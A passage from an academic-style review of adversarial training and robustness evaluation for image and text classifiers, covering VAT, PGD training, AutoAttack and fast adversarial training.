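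A small weakness of the quadratic formula is that it gives the same value for $r$ and $-r$, so it identifies the worst line but not which direction along it is worse. In this example, at $p = 0.99$, the true divergence is about 0.0015 for a step towards the boundary and 0.0011 for a step away from it. The random vector $d$ determines which of the two steps the program takes.

### Worst direction against random direction

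To check whether the search mattered, the group compared VAT with random perturbation training, which uses the same penalty but replaces $r_{\text{vadv}}$ with a random vector of length $\varepsilon$. The figures are error rates on unseen test images, averaged over several runs with different starting weights. The last three rows show semi-supervised runs, which used the remaining training images without labels.

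| Data | Labels | Random perturbation | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

On MNIST with all its labels, the same network without either penalty had an error of 1.11%. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses the labels to choose the perturbation direction, reduced this to 0.79% with an $L_\infty$ budget and 0.71% with an $L_2$ budget. VAT reached 0.64% without using labels to choose the direction. The ladder network, which has a specialized architecture, had the lowest error at 0.57%.

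VAT's advantage over random noise was greatest on MNIST with 100 labels, where it cut the error rate by four-fifths, to 1.36%. The best methods based on generative models did better, and one had reached 0.93%.

A larger network reduced the CIFAR-10 error with 4,000 labels to 14.18% and the SVHN error to 5.77%. Adding entropy minimisation lowered them to 13.15% and 4.28%. The entropy term, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ averaged over the inputs, is large when a model spreads its probability over several classes, so minimising it encourages confident predictions. This complements VAT because a model could also keep its predictions steady by giving all classes similar probabilities on every input. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images reduced the errors to 10.55% and 3.86%, the best published results on both tasks at the time.

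Random noise probably does less than VAT because, on average, it penalises the mean of the eigenvalues of $H$, whereas VAT penalises the largest. In the two-input example, a random perturbation causes half the penalty of the worst one on average. If the model were sensitive in only one direction for an image with 3,072 pixel values, the fraction would be 1 in 3,072. A developer can compensate with a larger budget or a larger $\alpha$, but the noise then also flattens the model in directions where it was already smooth enough.

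Random directions also make the gradients noisier from one update to the next. On MNIST, this noise, relative to the size of the average gradient, was up to three times as large as with VAT. To test whether the noise alone explained the gap, the group averaged nine random perturbations per update, which cuts the noise to a third, and gave random perturbation training its own best $\alpha$ of 7. It still did worse than VAT with one perturbation and $\alpha = 1$, so the choice of direction must account for part of the benefit.

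### How much unlabelled data really helps

Benchmarks of this kind remove the labels from most of the images in a fully labelled dataset and treat those images as unlabelled. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, doubted that developers could learn much about real problems this way. They rebuilt the main methods on the same network and ran 1,000 trials of automatic tuning for each method and for a baseline trained only on the labelled images.

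On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, VAT reduced the error from the baseline's 20.26% to 13.86%. Mean Teacher, which compares a model's predictions with those of a running average of its past weights, had an error of 15.87%. Pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own confident guesses, had an error of 17.78%. VAT with entropy minimisation had the lowest error, at 13.13%. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the error was 12.83% for the baseline, 5.63% for VAT and 5.35% for VAT with entropy minimisation.

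But the gains over the baseline were smaller than earlier papers had suggested, because those papers had often put too little effort into the baseline. One had reported that a method reduced error from 34.85% to 12.36%, while the new comparison found a reduction from 20.26% to 16.37% for the same method.

Two alternatives needed no unlabelled images. A network trained first on ImageNet and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images had an error of 12.09%, lower than any of the semi-supervised methods. Some of the improvement came from classes the two datasets share, but the error rose only to 12.91% when the researchers removed 252 similar ImageNet classes. A larger network with strong regularisation, trained on the 4,000 images alone, had an error of 13.4%. Pretraining on ImageNet failed on SVHN, whose house numbers look little like ImageNet photographs, so this method depends on having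 a suitable labelled dataset to start from.

Unlabelled data can also do harm. Oliver and colleagues trained networks to recognise six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 and varied how many of the classes in the unlabelled images were among those six. With enough mismatch, the semi-supervised methods did worse than the baseline. This is a serious problem for anyone who collects unlabelled images from the internet, many of which will belong to none of the classes of interest. The researchers did not retune the methods for this experiment, and acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap.

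Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, identified another limit of VAT, which comes from the shape of its search region. The penalty smooths predictions only within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each input, so two pictures of the same object more than $2\varepsilon$ apart may still get different labels. A larger $\varepsilon$ can move a picture across the true class boundary, and VAT then trains the model to ignore a real difference. The $\varepsilon$ that worked best on CIFAR-10 in 2017 was already close to this point, and Miyato and colleagues describe the perturbed images as "on the verge of total corruption".

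Suzuki and Sato therefore replaced added noise with changes that keep the class intact, such as shifts, stretches and changes of colour. Their method searches for the worst setting of the parameters, such as the six that define an affine transformation (a combination of moving, rotating, scaling and skewing). The derivation still applies, because some setting leaves the picture unchanged and the gradient there is again zero. Their method had lower error than VAT in the test setting of Oliver's group. FixMatch, another method from 2020, outperformed VAT on the same benchmarks without any adversarial search. It uses a model's confident prediction on a lightly altered image as the label for a heavily distorted copy.

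### From pixels to word embeddings

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. They first rescaled the embeddings to a fixed average and spread. Otherwise, the network could have learned embeddings so large that any perturbation within the budget would be negligible.

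Their main test was classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews for training. They started from a network already trained to predict the next word. The network's error was 7.39% with ordinary training, 6.78% with random perturbations on all the reviews, 6.21% with label-based adversarial training and 5.91% with VAT.

The embeddings also changed. Training a network to predict the next word tends to give "good" and "bad" similar embeddings, because both fit in the same places in a sentence. In the baseline network, "good" was the fourth-closest word to "bad". After training with either adversarial method, it was the 36th, because the training kept small changes to the embeddings from reversing the meaning of a review.

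VAT did not always help. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while label-based adversarial training lowered it to 16.8% and combining the two lowered it to 16.6%. There were fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets and nearly eight million unlabelled reviews. The researchers suspect that the penalty on the unlabelled text outweighed the labelled loss, so the network's predictions became more stable but less accurate.

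In 2019 and 2020, several groups applied these ideas to BERT and RoBERTa, language models that developers pre-train on large amounts of plain text and then fine-tune on a particular task. Fine-tuning data is often scarce, so a large model can easily overfit it.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) added a VAT penalty on the embeddings to the fine-tuning loss. The penalty sums the KL divergences in both directions, so the order of the two predictions doesn't matter. A second term, called Bregman proximal point optimisation, discourages each update from changing the model's predictions too much. SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a task with only 2,500 training examples in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6%.

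The adversarial penalty accounts for only part of this gain. On RTE, accuracy was 70.8% with only the limit on updates and 71.2% with only the penalty, so either component alone gives almost the whole gain on this small task. The penalty matters more on MNLI, where accuracy fell to 84.8% without it.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbed embeddings in the same way but used the true labels, so it is ordinary adversarial training rather than VAT. Its novelty is that it saves computation. Each step of a multi-step attack computes a gradient with respect to the input, and the same backward pass can give the gradient with respect to the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over all the steps and applies them in one update, so the model learns from every intermediate perturbation as well as the last. On GLUE, a collection of nine language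 tasks that includes RTE and MNLI, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. Jiang's group compared SMART with FreeLB on eight of the GLUE tasks, and SMART did better on six.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied the VAT penalty during pre-training and called the method ALUM. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and the original word is often only one of several that would fit. A penalty based on that single word counts the others as mistakes, whereas VAT penalizes only changes in the model's predicted probabilities when the input is perturbed. Consistent with this, a heavier penalty worked better in pre-training, where they used $\alpha = 10$, compared with $\alpha = 1$ in fine-tuning.

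They pre-trained BERT for a million steps and added the penalty for the second half, which made each step take about 1.5 times as long. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 88.5 to 90.8. To account for the extra computation, they also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took roughly as long as ALUM. It scored 89.6, so nearly half of the gain came from longer training and the other 1.2 points came from the penalty.

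VAT is still used as a regulariser. *CPDA* (2026) applies it to time-series models that are trained on one source of data and must work on another that has no labels. The model's own guesses serve as labels for the new data, and the VAT penalty reduces the damage from wrong guesses. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses the same second-order derivation to make altered copies of radio signals for training a model that learns, from only a few labelled examples, to identify how a transmitter encodes its data. Outside classification, Terjék (2019) used VAT's search in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* for a type of GAN whose second network must not change its output too fast as its input changes. The search finds the places where that network breaks the limit.

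### How much security it gives

These applications use VAT to generalise better from limited labels. There is little evidence that it also stops an attacker.

In 2017, Miyato and colleagues ran one robustness test on two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with VAT and one without. They made virtual adversarial examples on each network and tested both networks on both sets. For perturbations just short of making the images unrecognisable, the VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes on either set. But the attack was the same label-free search that VAT uses in training. Robustness to the training attack is weak evidence of robustness to stronger ones, as the failure of Kurakin's ImageNet network under multi-step attacks had shown. The 2017 paper reports no test with PGD or any other multi-step attack that uses the correct label.

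There is also reason for doubt because a network could lower VAT's penalty through a form of gradient masking, distorting the curvature near each training image instead of becoming smooth. With one power iteration, VAT chooses its direction from the curvature a millionth of a unit away from the image, then applies the full budget along that direction. Tramèr's group added a random step to FGSM to get around such distortion, but VAT's random step is far too short to do the same.

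The 2016 paper on text says the method is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. The second reason no longer holds for chat models with public weights, whose embeddings an attacker can change directly.

Zhu and colleagues also study accuracy rather than security, but they call an attacker who can change embeddings strictly stronger than one who can only change the text, because the first can make changes that no choice of words could. This is true only if the word changes are small enough to fit within the limit on embedding changes. SMART and ALUM limit the change to each embedding value to 0.00001, far less than the distance between two different words, so their penalties don't directly cover an attacker who swaps one word for another. Liu and colleagues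 cite one such attack that cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%.

Both groups did find gains on harder language tests. SMART raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1% on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, and Liu and colleagues report large improvements on ANLI and two similar collections. SMART's gain was uneven across ANLI's three rounds of questions. Accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3% on the third round but fell from 73.8% to 72.4% on the first. The questions in these tests are also fixed and were written without access to the model under test, so they measure how well a model handles difficult language, not how well it resists an attacker who can adapt to it.

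The penalty can serve as part of a defence if the search for the perturbation is strong enough. Jiang and colleagues point out that TRADES, a 2019 defence for image classifiers, uses a regulariser of the same form with an $L_\infty$ budget. TRADES searches for the perturbation with many steps of PGD instead of a single power iteration.

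## Multi-step adversarial training and the tests it survived, from 2017

Kurakin's group got no benefit from training on multi-step examples and wondered whether much larger networks would be needed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, succeeded with wide networks and small images. Other researchers have since attacked these models with much better tools and lowered their reported accuracy by only a few points, while many rival defences from the same period lost nearly all of theirs.

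### The min-max objective

The group started from a statement of what a robust classifier should achieve:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics, which began in 1939.

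If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no allowed perturbation can fool the network, whatever method an attacker uses. FGSM training addresses the same problem but approximates the inner maximisation crudely, with a single step. Goodfellow's group also gave half the weight to unaltered images, whereas here the network trains only on perturbed ones.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD solves the inner problem approximately. It repeats a small signed gradient step and brings the result back within the budget each time:

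$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection just clips each pixel separately.

For example, with a budget of 0.03, a pixel with the value 0.50 may end up anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53. If a higher value raises the loss and the step size is 0.02, the first step moves the pixel to 0.52. The second step would take it to 0.54, which is outside the budget, so the projection brings it back to 0.53.

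FGSM would have moved this pixel to 0.53 in a single step, so PGD's extra steps made no difference here. PGD helps because it computes a new gradient after each step. By the second step every other pixel has changed too, and the gradient for this one may have changed sign. In that case PGD moves the pixel back to 0.50, while FGSM would have left it at 0.53, which is now the wrong direction.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, which moves the attack away from the spot where gradient masking tends to be worst. Each image also gets a new starting point every time it comes up in training, so the group saw no reason to run several starts per batch. They used seven steps of 2 brightness levels with a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST.

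### Why the gradient at the worst point is enough

To lower the worst-case loss, a developer must know how it changes with the weights. The difficulty is that the worst perturbation itself depends on the weights, so each update moves it. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which the developer can ignore that movement. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss on one image and $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ for its worst case. If the gradient of $g$ with respect to the weights is continuous, the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ is the worst, then

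$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*).$$

So the developer can find the worst perturbation, treat it as fixed and compute an ordinary weight gradient there.

A toy case shows why. Let the loss be $g = \theta\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2$, with one weight $\theta = 0.6$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The worst perturbation is $\delta^* = \theta = 0.6$, so the worst-case loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and its slope in $\theta$ is 0.6. If $\delta$ stays fixed at 0.6, the loss is $0.6\,\theta - 0.18$, and the slope is again 0.6. The slopes match because $g$ is flat in $\delta$ at its maximum, so the movement of $\delta^*$ has no first-order effect on the loss.

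The theorem's assumptions don't fully hold in practice. The standard parts of real networks, such as rectified linear units (which output zero for any negative input), have kinks where the gradient jumps, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. PGD also finds only local maxima, so a worse perturbation may exist elsewhere within the attacker's budget. The theorem still applies within a smaller region where the perturbation PGD found is the worst, so the update still makes progress against that perturbation.

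Ties between perturbations cause a subtler problem. The group conclude that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, but their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises it. That is enough when there is a single worst perturbation, but not when several tie. Suppose two perturbations are equally bad, and their gradients with respect to two weights are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. A small step of size $t$ against the first gradient lowers the first loss by $5t$ but raises the second by $3t$, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the first weight would have reduced both losses. Exact ties are rare, but near-ties have a similar effect on steps of ordinary size, and the group's experiments suggest that near-ties are common.

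The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not prove that it works on real networks. In practice, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training, which supports the method.

### How good PGD is at finding the worst case

A deep network's loss has many separate peaks over thousands of pixel values, so maximising it appears hopeless. To find out how much the peaks differ in height, the group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were far lower on the adversarially trained ones.

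From this they conjectured that PGD is close to the best that any gradient-based attack can do, and that a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system needs to be secure only against attackers with realistic computing power. They acknowledged that an isolated, much higher peak could exist without any run finding it.

They describe the result as a path to "guaranteed" robustness, but the guarantee is empirical because it relies on no attack having found a much more damaging perturbation. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no allowed perturbation of a given input can change the network's answer, which covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Such proofs often understate a network's robustness considerably, and in 2020 certified defences still trailed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed.

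### Larger networks and the first results

A robust classifier has to give the right answer throughout a small box around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes than classifying only the images themselves correctly. On MNIST, the smallest networks learned the digits well with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. On CIFAR-10, the group compared a standard network with one ten times as wide. The figures are accuracies under white-box attacks with a budget of 8 levels.

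| Network and training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM rows repeat the pattern of the ImageNet experiments, with near-perfect accuracy against the training attack and zero against PGD. The extra width helped the PGD-trained network more on unaltered images (7.9 points) than on attacked ones (2.1 points), so size alone would not close the gap between 46% and 95%. Mądry and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker had to make the examples on a separately trained copy of the wide network.

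On MNIST, the trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under an attack of 40 PGD steps from one starting point, and to 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, 100 steps from 20 starting points.

The MNIST figure is less impressive than it looks. The group found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. In effect the layer compared each pixel with a threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels. This is close to the rounding trick Tramèr's group had used on MNIST. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training. Still, the network's robustness did not come from thresholds alone. When the group built networks by hand with the same features, a simple PGD attack fooled them on every test image.

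They published both models and invited anyone to break them.

### Seven of nine defences in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reported the first large test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed, without formal proof, that these defenses withstood white-box attackers. The researchers found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that the designer builds in, knowingly or not, rather than one the network learns during training. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

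Each way of hiding the gradient required a different attack technique. Some defences put a step with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression, in front of the classifier. The attacker can run the real defence on the forward pass and, when computing the gradient, replace that step with a smooth function that approximates it. If the step only cleans up the image, its output is close to its input, so treating it as if it did nothing works well enough for computing the gradient.

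Other defences made random changes to each image, so the gradient differed from one run to the next. Attackers can counter this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One such defence randomly resized and padded images, and its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". They reported that their ImageNet classifier kept 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, but an attack using averaged gradients reduced it to 0%.

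A third group of defences ran a long optimisation to clean up the input, which amounts to a very deep network whose gradients vanish or explode. One of these, which projected MNIST digits onto the images that a GAN could produce, was the one defence that partly withstood the attack, which succeeded on 45% of the images.

Only two defences did not depend on obfuscated gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8 levels. The other defence used multi-step examples made on an earlier model and one-step examples made on the model being trained. It kept only 15% accuracy at half that budget.

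A defence called thermometer encoding replaced each pixel with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues attacked the combination and reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The encoding had also made gradients hard to compute for the attack used in training, so the network trained on weak adversarial examples.

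They also listed signs that a defence is hiding gradients, such as one-step attacks beating multi-step ones, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, or an attacker with no limit on the perturbation sometimes failing. Mądry and colleagues had already checked their own model for all of these signs.

### Thirteen of thirteen in 2020

Researchers came to accept that a new defence needs testing against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. Hardly any papers did this in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this testing had helped. They chose 13 defences from recent leading conferences to cover different ideas, and got around all 13. In most cases, their attacks reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to that of an undefended baseline. They settled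 on the list before attacking anything and reported every case, so they did not get this result by picking easy targets.

Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers and used plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss function. If the loss is poorly chosen, even a perfect optimiser can fail to find a weakness, because the input with the highest loss may not be one that the classifier gets wrong.

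Many researchers claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, as had happened with thermometer encoding. They concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated" and have to be worked out by hand for each defence.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

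Few reviewers have the time and expertise to attack every new defence by hand. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). They meant it as the minimum test for any new defence, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks.

One weakness of PGD is that someone must choose the step size, and a bad choice can make a model look more robust than it is. Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found.

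The second weakness is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the raw scores 5, 3 and 1. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but the probability of the top class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that ignores the scale, the difference of logits ratio:

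$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the first class is correct, the example gives $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$, before and after the multiplication. The loss becomes positive only when the classifier is wrong.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a version of the DLR loss that aims at specific wrong classes. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image without using gradients, so it can expose models that seem robust only because their gradients are of little use to an attacker. Using varied attacks helps catch weaknesses that a single attack would miss. For example, one defence kept 89.48% accuracy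 against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the DLR loss.

The pair tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The 2017 CIFAR-10 model, which had a clean accuracy of 87.14%, lost only three points of robust accuracy, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from 89.62% to 88.50%. Of the 24 other CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, 15 scored lower than the 2017 one, including several that their papers had claimed were the best available. Most of the highest-scoring models used variations on PGD training.

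AutoAttack took away only three points, which is decent evidence for the 2017 conjecture about gradient-based attacks. But the conjecture was not exactly right, since plain PGD with 20 steps had missed some of the model's errors.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its leaderboard, so it lists the same 44.04%. To keep a fixed test meaningful, Croce and colleagues exclude the kinds of defence that had caused trouble in 2018: classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation on each input. They rerun every evaluation, flag results that look unreliable, and publish a lower figure when someone finds a better attack. They admit that the exclusions may bias the ranking, but prefer this to listing defences that nobody can measure properly.

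Both tools are still the standard. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe AutoAttack as the usual test of robustness, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark. But a fixed test becomes easier to beat over time. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, cites a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It is designed for losses with two terms, where the gradient of one term can be much larger than the other's and push the attack in a poor direction. Talluri also cites a finding that the TRADES defence can mask gradients at some settings.

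### Making it cheaper

Training against a $K$-step attack takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. With seven steps, training the wide CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one graphics card. For ImageNet, one group used 128 cards and another used 53.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, avoided most of this cost with the saving that FreeLB later made for language models, in which one backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the input. Their "free" training updates both after every pass:

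1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation.
2. Run one forward and backward pass, which gives both gradients.
3. Update the weights with one gradient and the perturbation with the other, and clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch $m$ times, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

To keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training, they divide the number of passes through the data by $m$.

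With $m = 8$, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.82%, compared with 45.84% for the PGD-trained network. The method also made adversarial training on ImageNet possible in about two days on four GPUs. However, the network sees less variety when batches are repeated, and clean accuracy falls as $m$ grows, from 91.45% with two repeats to 83.94% with ten.

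Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to the one-step attack that everyone had given up on. They suspected that free training worked mainly because each step began from a non-zero perturbation, left over from the previous batch. If so, FGSM might need nothing more than a random starting point:

$$\delta = \text{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big), \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon].$$

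Tramèr's group had tried a random step in 2017 without success, but their step moved every pixel by the same amount, so the final change to a pixel was always zero or the full budget. Here the change can also be anything in between. The results below are for a smaller CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels, tested with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
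|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

With shorter runs, Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, while the original PGD code took 83 hours on their hardware. Most of the speedup came from a smaller network, 16-bit arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls during training, which lets a network learn in far fewer passes. With the same changes, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack sped up training by a factor of less than three. Given a full run, PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than one-step training.

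Gradient masking could again explain the apparent robustness, so they trained small MNIST networks for which a solver could compute the exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Accuracy was 96.8% with one-step training and 96.7% with PGD, so the robustness was real in this setting. The solver could not handle larger budgets or CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, a later and stronger test, the published fast model scored 43.21% and the free one 41.47%, both a little below the 2017 model. Free training had previously scored slightly higher than PGD training under a PGD attack.

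Free training remains in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) relies on it to produce the robust models for its experiments.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well for a while, and then the model loses its robustness to PGD within a single epoch, or pass through the data. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such collapse around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

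The simplest remedy is to check PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop before the collapse. This made FGSM without a random start usable, but the model reached only 38.86% robust accuracy and 71.14% clean accuracy because training had to stop early.

The reason the random start helps has been harder to establish. Wong and colleagues thought the network needs training on perturbations from the whole range of the budget, not only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every final perturbation to a corner. Robustness should have fallen if variety were essential, but it was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD.

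They propose instead that the random start works because it makes the perturbation shorter. FGSM assumes that the loss is linear across the whole budget, and this assumption is more accurate over short distances. With a random start, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 10, the clipped perturbation is, on average, as long as one that moves every pixel by about 7 levels. So they ran FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start. With early stopping in both runs, this gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start. The random start worked for budgets up to 9 levels, but at 10 the network's robust accuracy was zero.

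In their account, the collapse happens when the loss stops being close to linear around the training images. They measured this by comparing the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between the two is 1 when the loss is linear and about 0 when the gradients are unrelated, and it dropped steeply at the moment of collapse. Their fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps the two gradients aligned:

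$$\lambda\,\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big).$$

With the penalty, one-step training avoided the collapse even at large budgets and came close to ten-step PGD. At 16 levels, random starts with early stopping had reached 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD. The penalty adds computation to each update because it requires differentiating a gradient.

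*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, in which random starts help a network recover from a collapse rather than avoid it. Its main experiment used FGSM training without random starts, switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, whereas training with random starts alone failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. Although their explanations differ, both groups agree that the variety of the perturbations is not what matters, and both found that random starts eventually fail.

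*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that, with longer training, random starts only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Its method instead starts the single step from a perturbation found earlier in training, which is already partly adversarial, so one step achieves some of what two would. Other methods learn a good starting point for each image, or add stronger noise and skip the clipping. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these fixes, including GradAlign, and concludes that none of them adequately explains the mechanism.

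Researchers were still working on catastrophic overfitting in 2026. *SORA* (2026) proposes one-step training with second-order attacks, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. This approach makes sense if catastrophic overfitting starts when the loss stops being linear. The paper includes plain FGSM training among its baselines to show which methods avoid the problem.

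## The loss of ordinary accuracy and the limits of a single kind of attack, from 2018

Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network held up under years of attacks, but it labelled only 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. This loss matters because nearly all the inputs a deployed model receives are unaltered. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that a self-driving car rarely encounters an adversarial street sign, so its designer may prefer the more accurate model and give up robustness.

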